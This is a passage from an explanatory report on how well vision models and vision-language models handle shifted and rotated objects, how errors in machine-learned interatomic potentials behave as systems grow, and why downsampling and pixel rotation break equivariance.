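The nearest-picture test is strict. If two pictures are almost equally similar to a photograph, a tiny change in the representation can change which one is nearest, so 62.4% does not mean that the other representations changed a lot. But some outputs did change a lot. For one photograph of a golf ball, DINOv2's probability for the correct label swung widely as the window slid sideways by a few pixels. Shifman and Weiss attribute the oscillations to the fixed grid of patches that DINOv2, a vision transformer, uses. A shift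 changes the contents of every patch, and training on more photographs does not change the grid. Shifman and Weiss could raise DINOv2's 62.4% to about 95% without retraining, by letting a fixed rule choose which crop the network processes.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

Turns in depth cause much larger failures. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects that appear in traffic, such as school buses and fire trucks, and tested Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, on the images. It labelled 83% of ordinary views correctly, but when objects were randomly rotated and positioned, it labelled only 3% of poses correctly for the median object.

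Rotation explains only part of that loss. The random positions included distant ones, where the object looks small, and the correct answers clustered at close range. But changing a single angle could also cause an error, in some cases with a turn of only 8°. Alcorn and colleagues then added failing poses of the 30 objects to the training set, which did little to improve recognition of other objects of the same classes. This fits Perin and Deny's later finding that a network does not transfer what it learns about poses from one class to another.

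Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, compared 38 networks trained on 1 million to 3.6 billion images. They rendered 17 objects and rotated each about one axis at a time. Accuracy fell by 29.5 points on average when objects were rotated out of their usual poses. EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million images with a method called Noisy Student, had the smallest drop, 14.5 points.

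Networks with very large training sets generally did best, which supports the scale argument, but dataset size alone was not enough. A smaller EfficientNet, trained the same way as EfficientNet-L2 but with 66 million weights instead of 480 million, did about as well as many networks trained on far fewer images. SWAG, a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion images, did not beat EfficientNet-L2. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student, the method used to train EfficientNet-L2, rotated and sheared the training images, while SWAG's training only cropped and flipped them. Some of the apparent benefit of scale may therefore come from augmentation.

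EfficientNet-L2 was also robust to the kind of rotation its augmentation covered. Rotating the whole picture barely affected it, but turning the object in depth did, and all the networks were weakest when the object had turned 90° in depth. Turning objects about three axes at once lowered the 38 networks' accuracy by 6 to 16.5 points more than rotation about one axis did. When Abbas and Deny also changed the object's size, the total drop reached 24.5 points for the best network and 78.2 for the worst.

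For most networks, accuracy on objects that were both rotated and resized was close to the product of the accuracies on each change alone. A network that is right on 90% of rotated objects and 80% of resized ones would then be right on about 72% of objects with both changes. Each additional kind of variation lowers accuracy further in the same way, and photographs that combine several unusual conditions are rare even in a huge collection.

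The networks did better when Abbas and Deny tested them on photographs that people took while walking around everyday objects. The networks' average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks with very large training sets did nearly as well on these as on the ordinary ones. People walking around a chair photograph it from several sides but seldom from below, so these pictures are closer to what a web collection already contains.

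### People who get only a glance

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people and 12 models to choose between two names for pictures of 51 objects, rendered both upright and in odd poses. With unlimited time, people chose correctly for 98.9% of the odd poses. Five large vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects but 67.1% on odd poses. Guessing gives 50%, so a network that recognised a third of the objects and guessed the rest would score about 67%.

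The choice of pictures made the test harder for networks. Ollikka and colleagues picked nearly half of the odd poses because an EfficientNet had misclassified them, and they offered its mistaken label as the wrong answer. On the odd poses that the EfficientNet had classified correctly, the five networks still averaged 80.0%, while people were nearly perfect.

People lost most of their advantage over the networks when they had little time to process each picture. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by flickering noise that interrupts further visual processing. At 40 milliseconds, people's accuracy was 90.2% on upright objects but 69.8% on odd poses, close to the networks' average. At 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on odd poses was 88.4%.

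Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people need extra mental processing to recognise an object in an odd pose, though they can't say which kind. The brain may gather more evidence over time, or pass signals back and forth between visual areas. The five networks make a single pass through their layers, however hard the picture is. If people's robustness depends on the extra processing, adding training images may be an inefficient way to reproduce it.

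The networks and people had similar error rates but made different errors. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while people usually got it right even at a glance. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which the networks could do from fine detail.

The same experiment tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. On odd poses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%, GPT-4o scored 84.8%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, which is about the same as people. These models are from 2024, so their scores are little evidence about current ones. But the Gemini result shows that a model without a rotation guarantee can match people on a fixed set of odd poses. Ollikka and colleagues don't know why it did so well. It may have used the two offered names to reinterpret the picture, or its training data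 may have been different.

The kind of training data can matter. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested VGGT, a network trained on several views of the same scene, on picking out the object whose 3D shape differed from the others. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, VGGT scored 83.0, people 78.9 and DINOv2-Large 28.5. VGGT uses DINOv2-Large as its visual encoder, so the gain came from what VGGT adds to it. The likely reason is the training on several views, although VGGT's ability to compare pictures directly may also have helped.

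### Naming a turned object and measuring the turn

Vision-language models tested in 2026 were good at naming turned objects but much worse at judging how far the objects had turned. The first task calls for invariance and the second for something closer to equivariance.

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs of pictures, each made up of an original and a copy rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°, and asked which of seven objects they showed. Both models identified the object correctly for every photograph and for at least 94% of sketches. This is a fairly easy test because the models could also see the unrotated picture.

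The models then had to say whether the second picture could be a rotated copy of the first. In half of the pairs, it came from a different original. On photographs, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%. They did much worse on single characters turned by 10° to 90°. The table gives each model's overall accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, and the share of truly rotated pairs it recognised.

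| Characters | GPT-5.2, accuracy | GPT-5.2, rotations recognised | Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Pro, rotations recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed English | 74.3 | 53.4 | 89.3 | 78.6 |
| Handwritten English | 67.8 | 39.1 | 68.3 | 37.0 |
| Handwriting in 50 scripts | 75.6 | 70.2 | 76.9 | 55.1 |

Qiu and colleagues argue that the models match pictures by naming what is in them, and fail when there is no familiar name to use. The gap between photographs and characters supports this. But both models did worse on handwritten English letters than on the mixture of 50 scripts, many of them rare, which familiarity can't explain. Results also depended on the prompt. Adding two worked examples raised the share of rotated Malayalam characters that GPT-5.2 recognised from 34% to 85%, with hardly any more false alarms, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's share from 38% to 34%.

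Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, used photographs of 73 products on a turntable, so they knew the exact angle between any two views. They tested 12 models in work published in October 2026. The strongest was GPT-5.4, whose results appear here in percent:

| Question | Guessing | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50.0 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| Is the turn under 60°, 60° to 120°, or over 120°? | 33.3 | 53.1 | 88.9 |
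| Is the turn less than, equal to or more than 90°? | 33.3 | 40.3 | 93.3 |
| How many degrees is the turn? | 11.1 | 39.5 | 56.5 |

The 97.9% is less impressive than it looks. Every pair without a turn consisted of the same photograph twice, so a model could answer correctly by noticing any difference. When asked for the angle in degrees, GPT-5.4 chose 0°, 90° or 180° for 68.9% of pairs, although these were correct for only a third. Three smaller open models did so for at least 91.8% of pairs, and for nearly all pairs even when Wang, Cai and colleagues removed the pictures. Those answers came largely from a habit of the language model. The test also capped answers at 32 tokens (short pieces of text), which left little room for step-by-step working, so the results may understate what GPT-5.4 could do.

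The open models' internal states contained more information about the turn than their answers reflected. For each of the three models, a linear classifier reading the internal state just before the answer estimated the range of the turn better than the model did. Wang, Cai and colleagues then trained a small decoder to extract the range from an early layer of the vision component and gave its estimate to the model as text. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the question with three ranges from 40.7% to 66.7%. Its visual layers had therefore kept much of the information about the pose, but the model did not use it when answering.

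Predicting the result of a turn was even harder. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short strings of characters that become other characters when turned by 180°, as a 6 becomes a 9. Seven of nine open models could read both the original and the turned string about 90% of the time or more. When the models were shown only the original and asked what it would read after the turn, the best of the nine was right for 6.1% of strings. The models also struggled when given the strings as typed text, so vision is not the only cause.

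Vision-language models had similar trouble when the camera moved instead of the object. *Lost in Space?* (2026) tested how well they could judge how the camera's position had changed, and the best of them did worse than SIFT, a classical method that matches small features between two photographs. People did better when the change of view was large, while the models often scored below chance.

### The newest models

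A search up to early December 2026 found no tests of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 on rotated or oddly posed objects. The scores above come from older models and may be well out of date.

The closest evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) tested it on 55 vision benchmarks and found strong results in 3D perception and visual reasoning, where its scores on several tasks approached or matched the best available reference scores. Larger gaps remained on tasks that need precise metric geometry, which estimating an angle also requires.

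*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark that tested GPT-6 Astra among other models, lists misread orientation or facing among the common causes of error. In pooled results from several systems on 387 tasks, these misreadings accounted for 117 failures when the models answered directly and 93 when they could work in several steps. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-6 Astra and three other models mistook a face turned towards the viewer for eye contact, although the eyes were looking left. The paper does not report how common such errors are.

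## Do errors grow when a model is run on larger systems than it was trained on?

Machine-learned interatomic potentials, such as PET, are models that predict energies and forces for systems with any number of atoms. They are trained on quantum-mechanical calculations for tens or hundreds of atoms, but chemists often use them to simulate thousands. These simulations, called molecular dynamics, use the model to compute the forces, move every atom by a tiny step and repeat this millions of times.

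The error in the total energy usually grows with the number of atoms. The error per atom does not have to grow, and a growing total error is sometimes harmless.

### Locality makes larger systems possible

Most potentials assume *locality*. They write the energy as a sum with one term per atom,

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon(\text{neighbourhood of atom } i),$$

where the neighbourhood contains the atoms within a cutoff distance, typically about 6 Å. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.) The same function $\varepsilon$ serves every atom, so a model trained on 100 atoms can run on 10,000. Each term should stay as accurate as before if its neighbourhood resembles those in the training data.

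Real matter is only approximately local. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) explains that removing one atom should change the energy by nearly the same amount whether or not some distant atom is present. Electrical forces are the main exception because they fade slowly with distance.

Locality is a separate property from rotational symmetry. PET, the transformer that Domina and colleagues examined, works on local neighbourhoods but learns rotations from augmented data. Bigi and colleagues explain why designers can leave rotation to be learned but not other symmetries. They estimate how many transformed copies of a structure augmentation would need, assuming that the energy changes noticeably over about 0.1 Å. If the atoms that matter lie within 4 Å, a rotation can carry the outermost one anywhere on a sphere of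 that radius, which requires about

$$\frac{4\pi\,(4\ \text{Å})^2}{(0.1\ \text{Å})^2} \approx 20{,}000$$

copies. Large datasets come closer to this than it sounds, since they contain similar neighbourhoods in many orientations. Learning to ignore shifts would take about a million copies for a periodic cell 10 Å wide, and infinitely many for a structure that doesn't repeat. Learning to ignore the order of 30 neighbours would take 30! copies, or about $10^{32}$.

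The number of rotated copies depends on the size of the neighbourhood, not the size of the system, so a local potential can keep its learned rotational symmetry as the system grows. Without a cutoff, the number depends on the radius of the whole molecule. For a radius of 20 Å, the same formula gives about 500,000 copies.

Strictly local models therefore pass Hänseroth and Dreßler's repeated-crystal test to within rounding error, even if their rotational symmetry is only approximate.

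Hooven, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Extrapolation of Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Organic and Polymeric Systems* that the requirement of familiar neighbourhoods is a real restriction. They studied alkanes, chains of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached. They trained eight potentials, each on a liquid of a single chain length from one to eight carbons, and tested each on the other lengths. All eight used MACE, an architecture with built-in rotational equivariance.

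Excluding methane, force errors on other chain lengths fell from 20–30 to 3–6 millielectronvolts per ångström (meV/Å) once the training chain had four carbons, the shortest chain that can twist about a central bond. The errors barely improved with training chains longer than six carbons. A six-carbon chain already contains a carbon three places from the end, whose surroundings resemble those in the middle of a longer chain.

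The energies transferred less well. Their errors were far above 1 meV per atom, but much of the error was a constant offset that depended on the ratio of carbon to hydrogen. Forces are slopes of the energy, so a constant offset does not affect them and can grow with the system without disturbing a simulation.

### How orientation errors add up

An error that changes with orientation can be more harmful than a constant one. For example, if a model without exact rotational symmetry has an orientation-dependent error of 0.1 meV per atom, and that per-atom error stays the same in larger systems, the total error for 10,000 atoms is 1 eV.

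In a disordered liquid, the neighbourhoods point in all directions. Their errors are then roughly independent, and the positive ones largely cancel the negative ones. The typical total is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.1\ \text{meV} = 10\ \text{meV}.$$

In a crystal, every repeated cell points the same way and has the same error, so nothing cancels:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.1\ \text{meV} = 1\ \text{eV}.$$

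Both errors should be compared with the thermal energy $k_BT$, which is about 26 meV at room temperature. A simulation visits a state $e^{E/k_BT}$ times less often if its energy is higher by $E$. An error of 10 meV shifts the odds between two orientations by a factor of about 1.5, and an error of 1 eV by about $5 \times 10^{16}$. The aligned error exceeds the thermal energy from 260 atoms upward, and the independent error only from about 68,000.

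Even the aligned error matters only if the orientation can change or someone compares the energies of crystals in different orientations. A crystal that fills a fixed periodic simulation cell keeps one orientation, so its error is another constant offset, but a free nanocrystal could rotate towards a falsely favoured orientation.

Simulations so far support the favourable estimate for liquids. In *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024) trained PET on 1,593 configurations of liquid water with random rotations, then simulated 512 molecules (1,536 atoms) for a nanosecond. If the orientation errors reinforced one another, the molecules would prefer certain directions in space, but their directions were almost perfectly uniformly distributed. Diffusion also matched that of a version of PET that averaged its predictions over 36 orientations.

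The clearest errors appeared in the smallest system, a single water molecule in a vacuum. These surroundings were unfamiliar to PET, which had been trained only on liquid water. A spurious torque made the molecule's axis of rotation drift, and some orientations were favoured by a fraction of $k_BT$. In these tests, unfamiliar atomic surroundings caused more error than adding atoms did.

Langer and colleagues also tested ice, in which errors could align. They compared nine arrangements of the hydrogen atoms, whose energies can differ by only 0.3 meV per molecule. PET's asymmetry changed the relative energies by about 0.02 meV per molecule. For 10,000 molecules these figures become 3 eV and 0.2 eV, but because both grow in proportion, a larger crystal would not change which arrangement has the lower energy. The test did not compare one crystal at different orientations, so it does not measure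 the aligned error in the illustration. Langer and colleagues also did not increase the size of the liquid in steps, which would have revealed any trend. They warn that no amount of testing can rule out rare cases with grossly unphysical predictions.

Errors that align across atoms can still be made to cancel over time. Before each force calculation, the program rotates the whole system at random, and afterwards it rotates the forces back. The average of these forces over all rotations is exactly equivariant. Langer and colleagues found no preferred directions in bulk water with this method. It adds slight noise to the forces, which a gentle thermostat (the part of a simulation that keeps the temperature steady) can compensate for. According to Bigi and colleagues, the method prevents systematic errors in long simulations and adds negligible computation.

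Models that give up more than rotational symmetry have had more trouble with larger systems. Eissler, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *How simple can you go?*, built MD-ET, a transformer with no distance cutoff, so every pair of atoms interacts. After fine-tuning, it stayed stable for the full 300 picoseconds of a standard test on four small molecules, including aspirin and ethanol, but its energy rose uncontrollably on larger structures.

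Rotation is probably not the main cause of MD-ET's failure. MD-ET predicts forces directly instead of computing them as slopes of an energy. Such forces can add energy to the simulation by doing net work on atoms that move around a closed loop. Eissler and colleagues note that Bigi and co-workers had earlier found runaway temperatures in every model of this kind they studied. MD-ET also lacks a cutoff, so its failure can't be attributed to any one missing property.

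### Small average errors and a wrong distribution

Adding up per-atom errors makes sense only if the errors measured on test data also hold in the simulation, and they may not. Ananth and Yue (2026) prove in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* that a potential can have tiny average errors in both energy and force while its simulations sample an almost entirely wrong distribution of configurations.

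A simulation at a fixed temperature should visit each configuration $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-V(x)/k_BT}$, where $V$ is the true energy. Training minimises the error averaged over likely configurations, so it barely penalises errors in configurations that the real system rarely visits. Ananth and Yue give the model a well of falsely low energy among these rare configurations.

Some invented numbers show why this works. Take 100 atoms and a set of odd configurations with a true probability of $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. Let the model underestimate their energy by 2 $k_BT$ per atom, which is 200 $k_BT$ in total, and be exactly right everywhere else. The average energy error is below $10^{-41}$ $k_BT$, and no test set will ever include one of these configurations. But the model multiplies their weight by $e^{200}$, so their weight relative to everything else becomes

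$$e^{-100} \times e^{200} = e^{100}.$$

A long enough simulation would spend practically all its time there.

Ananth and Yue measure the effect of the errors by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those that don't overlap. In their theorem, as the number of atoms grows, the average errors shrink exponentially while the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast. The faulty potential is smooth, and its forces are derivatives of an energy.

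In another of their constructions, the long-run distribution is nearly right, but the simulation takes too long to reach it. The model matches the energy and forces of every training configuration exactly, but it has a small basin around each one. A simulation that starts from a training configuration stays in its basin for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms.

The first problem can persist in potentials that are local and exactly symmetric. Each atom's surroundings can be described by a number that rotation leaves unchanged, such as a smoothed count of its neighbours. A potential could then equal the true energy minus a small amount for each atom whose number falls in a window typical of some wrong structure, such as a competing crystal form. It is still a sum of local terms, and its forces still rotate with the system. In the right structure, atoms rarely fall in the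 window, so the average error per atom is tiny and does not grow with the system. In the wrong structure, every atom's energy is too low by the subtracted amount.

Suppose the wrong structure's energy is 0.1 $k_BT$ per atom higher than the right one's, but the model underestimates it by 0.2 $k_BT$ per atom, about 5 meV at room temperature. With 10 atoms, the wrong structure should be 2.7 times less likely than the right one, but the model makes it 2.7 times more likely. Both factors grow to 22,000 with 100 atoms and to about $3 \times 10^{43}$ with 1,000 atoms. The error per atom is the same at all three sizes, so testing on a small system doesn't show that the model's probabilities will be accurate for a large one.

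Locality may still limit how hard such an error is to detect. Without it, the average error can shrink towards zero as atoms are added. In the local construction, the average error cannot fall below a minimum set by how many atoms each term can take into account, so a sufficiently precise test could in principle detect it.

These are worst-case constructions. Ananth and Yue say they do not imply that any particular potential fails, and that nobody knows how often training produces one that does. The local version also assumes, among other things, that the wrong structure can be recognised from its local surroundings and is not too improbable.

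An extra condition restores the right distribution. The model must never underestimate the energy by more than $\delta$, for any configuration at all. It must also not overestimate by more than $\delta'$ on a set of configurations that holds at least $1-\eta$ of the true probability. The first requirement means that no configuration's weight rises by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/k_BT}$. The second keeps the total weight from falling below $(1-\eta)\,e^{-\delta'/k_BT}$ times its true value. Dividing the two shows that no configuration can be more than

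$$\frac{e^{(\delta+\delta')/k_BT}}{1-\eta}$$

times as likely as it should be. The total variation distance is then at most $1 - e^{-(\delta+\delta')/k_BT} + \eta$. If $\delta+\delta'$ is 0.1 $k_BT$ and $\eta$ is 0.01, it is at most about 0.105.

This condition is hard to meet for large systems because $\delta$ and $\delta'$ limit errors in the total energy. At room temperature, a limit of 0.1 $k_BT$ is 2.6 meV, or 0.00026 meV per atom for 10,000 atoms. The condition also does not limit how long a simulation takes to reach the right distribution. The construction with basins around the training configurations satisfies it, but simulations still get stuck.

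Ananth and Yue illustrated the theory with a simplified argon crystal, for which they could calculate the correct distribution exactly. They trained a separate network at each size from 16 to 128 atoms, with neither symmetry nor locality built in. Two further versions included a fixed energy term that confines the atoms. In one, the term pulls the atoms towards their crystal positions like a spring. In the other, it is zero near the training data and rises steeply outside it. The table gives the atoms' mean squared displacement in the simulation divided by the correct value, so 1 means the two match.

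| Atoms | No confining term | Spring-like pull | Steep wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 96 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 112 | 8.90 | 3.30 | 1.01 |
| 128 | 641 | 2.25 | 1.02 |

Force errors on held-out configurations were tiny at every size. Yet at 128 atoms all four runs without a confining term left the crystal, and increasing the training set from 80,000 to 500,000 configurations hardly helped. Each network ran at the size it had trained on, so the experiment doesn't test extrapolation to larger systems, but it shows that more atoms alone can make a simulation less reliable. A steep confining wall prevented the escape, although it doesn't guarantee the theorem's condition. Practical potentials have locality and usually much more built in, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often they fail.

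### A water layer three times as thick

*False Metallization in Short-Ranged Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Parker, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that grows with system size in realistic potentials with exact rotational symmetry. The study compared two versions of MACE for water on copper. The short-ranged version has a 6 Å cutoff and two rounds in which atoms exchange information with their neighbours, so each atom's energy depends on its surroundings up to 12 Å away. The long-ranged version also predicts electric charges and dipoles for the atoms, and adds the energy of their electrical interactions at any distance.

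Both versions trained on a quantum-mechanical simulation of 165 water molecules, which form a layer about 30 Å thick. Their validation errors were nearly identical. The energy error was 0.14 meV per atom for both, and the force errors were 48.6 and 46.2 meV/Å. They also predicted almost the same density of water at each height above the copper.

They differed in how the molecules were oriented. A water molecule has a slightly positive side and a slightly negative one, which makes it a dipole. When many dipoles line up, they create an electric field that opposes their alignment. That field extends across the whole layer, and a model with a reach of 12 Å can't represent it.

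The total dipole fluctuated much more in the short-ranged simulation than in the quantum-mechanical one. A large total dipole means a large voltage across the layer. In about 26% of the sampled configurations, the voltage was so large that quantum calculations showed the water conducting electricity like a metal. This hardly ever happened in the quantum-mechanical simulation, which the long-ranged model closely matched.

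The cause also explains why thickness matters. In a short-ranged model, the directions of molecules beyond each other's reach are unrelated, so the total dipole behaves like a random walk, and its variance grows in proportion to the number of molecules. The same square-root sum kept the liquid's orientation error small, but it is wrong for the total dipole, whose fluctuations level off in real water. In simulations of free-standing water layers, the short-ranged and long-ranged versions agreed at a thickness of about 15 Å and diverged in thicker layers. In periodic boxes of water, short-ranged models began to deviate when the box was longer than about four times their reach.

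Parker and colleagues tried to repair the short-ranged model by doubling the rounds of information exchange, which extended its reach to 24 Å, and by adding configurations with unusually large dipoles to the training data. On the 30 Å layer, the repaired model came close to the quantum-mechanical result because its reach covered nearly all of the layer. When they increased the layer to about 90 Å, or 497 molecules, the molecules again lined up across it, and the total dipole fluctuated more than in the long-ranged model, which had been trained only on the thin layer. They used the long-ranged model as the reference at 90 Å because there was no quantum-mechanical simulation of that size.

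Both short-ranged models in the 90 Å test had equivariant internal features as well as exactly symmetric outputs. Those features helped on the thin layer, where the dipole fluctuations improved steadily as the model's reach grew. The trend was less clear for models with only invariant internal features. But equivariance determines how a model responds when the whole system rotates, and it adds no information about molecules beyond the model's reach. Parker and colleagues conclude that short-ranged potentials will inevitably fail for large enough systems containing a polar liquid, and note that the general-purpose potentials for materials were all short-ranged as of March 2026.

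The reassuring result for 512 water molecules comes from a box about 25 Å wide, which is probably too small for the dipole problem to show. Langer and colleagues also compared PET with a rotation-averaged version of itself, which has the same limited reach, so their comparison isolates the effect of rotation and could not have revealed missing long-range forces.

### The part that exact symmetry removes

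Shen and colleagues' split of the squared error applies to systems of any size. Exact symmetry removes the equivariance error whether or not the errors of different atoms would have cancelled. In the crystal example, it removes the 1 eV that had built up.

Exact symmetry does not remove the error of the rotation-averaged prediction. Suppose an exactly symmetric model overestimates the energy of one crystal form by 0.1 meV per atom and gets a competing form right. For 10,000 atoms, the predicted energy difference between the two forms is wrong by 1 eV at every orientation. The local potential with a hidden discount and the short-ranged water models have errors of this kind, so both can be exactly equivariant and still fail as atoms are added.

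Learned rotational symmetry has held up well in the larger simulations tried so far when the model is local and the neighbourhoods resemble those in its training data. The documented failures that grew with size had other causes, and each needs its own remedy, such as explicit electrical forces for the water layer.

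## What does built-in equivariance fail to guarantee?

An exactly equivariant model can still make the same mistake at every pose, as the short-ranged models of water did. The code that implements an equivariant design may also be only approximately equivariant, and the inputs may vary in ways that the symmetry doesn't cover.

### Downsampling breaks shift equivariance

Convolution is exactly equivariant to whole-pixel shifts, except near the borders. But most image networks also shrink the image, often by keeping only every second position. The spacing between kept positions is the *stride*. Azulay and Weiss (2018) explain in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that a stride above 1 breaks this equivariance.

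*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of a row of eight pixels, 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Max-pooling with stride 2 divides the row into pairs and keeps the larger value of each, which gives 0 1 0 1. If the row shifts one pixel to the left, with the first value wrapping round to the end, it becomes 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0. Pooling then gives 1 1 1 1, which is not a shifted copy of 0 1 0 1. Many networks average over all positions before the final classification. That average is 0.5 for the original row and 1 for the shifted one, so the label can change.

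After a shift by two pixels, pooling gives 1 0 1 0, which is the old output moved by one place, so equivariance holds. This is guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of the stride, and strides multiply from layer to layer. InceptionResNetV2, a classifier, has a total stride of 60, so exact invariance should hold for one in 60 × 60 = 3,600 shifts.

Azulay and Weiss shrank photographs to about 100 pixels, placed them in a black frame, and found that moving the photograph by one pixel changed a pretrained network's label up to 30% of the time. With ordinary crops, the label changed 5% to 14% of the time for VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. These networks had trained on random crops, so they had learned some shift invariance, but mostly for pictures that resembled their training data. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of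 the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time.

The textbook remedy is to blur before discarding positions. Zhang takes the maximum of each neighbouring pair at every position, which turns the original row into 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. A blur then replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Keeping every second value gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 for the original row and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 for the shifted one. The two results still differ, but both average 0.75.

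The next layer can undo this repair. Suppose it subtracts 0.75 and sets negative results to zero, as the common ReLU operation does. The first row becomes 0 0.25 0 0.25 and the second becomes all zeros, so the averages differ again. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example. In their tests, a one-pixel shift still changed the labels that blurred networks gave to shrunken photographs about 15% of the time. The blur is still useful, though it doesn't guarantee invariance. On ordinary photographs, Zhang's blur raised the accuracy of a ResNet50 by 0.7 to 0.9 points and the rate at which its labels agreed between two random shifts by 0.8 to 2.1 points.

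Keeping every position in every layer gives exact shift invariance. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10, and it matched the accuracy of a similar network with strides, about 80%. Larger images require too much computation for this approach.

### Exact invariance to cyclic shifts

*Alias-free* networks keep the strides and restore the guarantee. They rely on the sampling theorem, by which evenly spaced samples determine a signal completely if it contains no wave faster than half the sampling rate. A faster wave produces the same samples as some slower one, an error called aliasing. If every layer meets this condition, its output represents a continuous signal exactly. Shifting the input by any distance, even a fraction of a pixel, then shifts that signal and leaves its average unchanged.

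Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, rebuilt a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, to meet the condition throughout. The main obstacle was the nonlinear function applied to each value, because functions such as ReLU have a sharp corner and create waves of unlimited frequency. They replaced it with a polynomial, $a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2$, whose coefficients the network learns. Squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency:

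$$\cos^2(\omega t) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(2\omega t).$$

Michaeli and colleagues' network doubles the sampling rate, applies the polynomial, filters out the new high frequencies and returns to the original rate. The normalisation step had also introduced aliasing because it scaled each pixel by its own factor, so they changed it to use one factor for the whole layer.

The test searched for the worst cyclic shift of each ImageNet photograph. The middle row shows a competing design that chooses which positions to keep so that they shift with the picture.

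| Network | Unchanged | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel shift | Worst shift within one pixel | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 77.8% | 84 hours |
| ConvNeXt, adaptive positions | 82.1% | 82.1% | 79.7% | 76.3% | 93 hours |
| ConvNeXt, alias-free | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 418 hours |

The adaptive design is exact for whole-pixel shifts, but it did worse than the ordinary network on shifts within one pixel. The alias-free network lost no accuracy under any shift. However, its accuracy was about one point lower to begin with, mostly because of the new normalisation, and it took nearly seven times as long to classify a picture. Its advantage grew on photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, where the other networks lost up to 23% of their accuracy to small shifts.

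When a camera moves, the pixels that enter the frame show parts of the scene that the old picture didn't contain. The shift is therefore not cyclic, and the new picture can't be computed from the old one. The equation $f(gx) = f(x)$ assumes that $x$ determines $gx$, so it doesn't apply here. If the shift moves the object out of the frame, even a perfect classifier should change its answer.

Michaeli and colleagues imitated camera motion by moving the crop within a larger photograph by up to 10 pixels. The alias-free network still had the highest worst-case accuracy, but it led ordinary ConvNeXt by only 2.9 points. Shifman and Weiss found failures even with one pixel of camera motion. The guarantee for cyclic shifts still applies when the background is uniform, as in a retina scan, because what enters the frame looks the same as what leaves it. It also applies to horizontal shifts of a 360°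 panorama, because the left and right edges join.

### Rotating a grid of pixels

Built-in equivariance to quarter-turns guarantees nothing at the angles in between, as tests of G-ResNet44 showed. Designers could add more orientations, but a square pixel grid maps onto itself only under quarter-turns.

An architecture can't be exactly equivariant to 30° rotations of a pixel image, because the rotations that a program performs on pixels do not form a group. When a picture centred at (0, 0) is rotated by 30°, the new value of the pixel at (1, 0) comes from the point (0.87, −0.50) in the original, which lies between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method, mixes their values with weights of 43%, 43%, 7% and 7%, which slightly blurs the picture. Twelve true rotations of 30° would return the original picture, but twelve interpolated ones return a blurrier version. The corners that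 leave the frame add a further error.

The errors from rotating pixel images can be large. Gandikota and colleagues turned each picture to a standard pose before classifying it, using a rule that would make the classifier exactly invariant if pictures were continuous. On CIFAR-10 it scored 85.4% on unrotated pictures, but 71.1% when they rotated each picture by whichever whole number of degrees was worst for the classifier. The drop probably comes from interpolation and from corners cut off by the rotation. It may be smaller at higher resolution, since CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide.

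Point clouds and molecules avoid the problem because they are stored as lists of coordinates, with no grid to realign, so the only error left is rounding error.

### Turning an object in front of a camera

Rotating a photograph on a table is different from rotating the object it shows, because turning a solid object hides some of its surfaces and reveals others.

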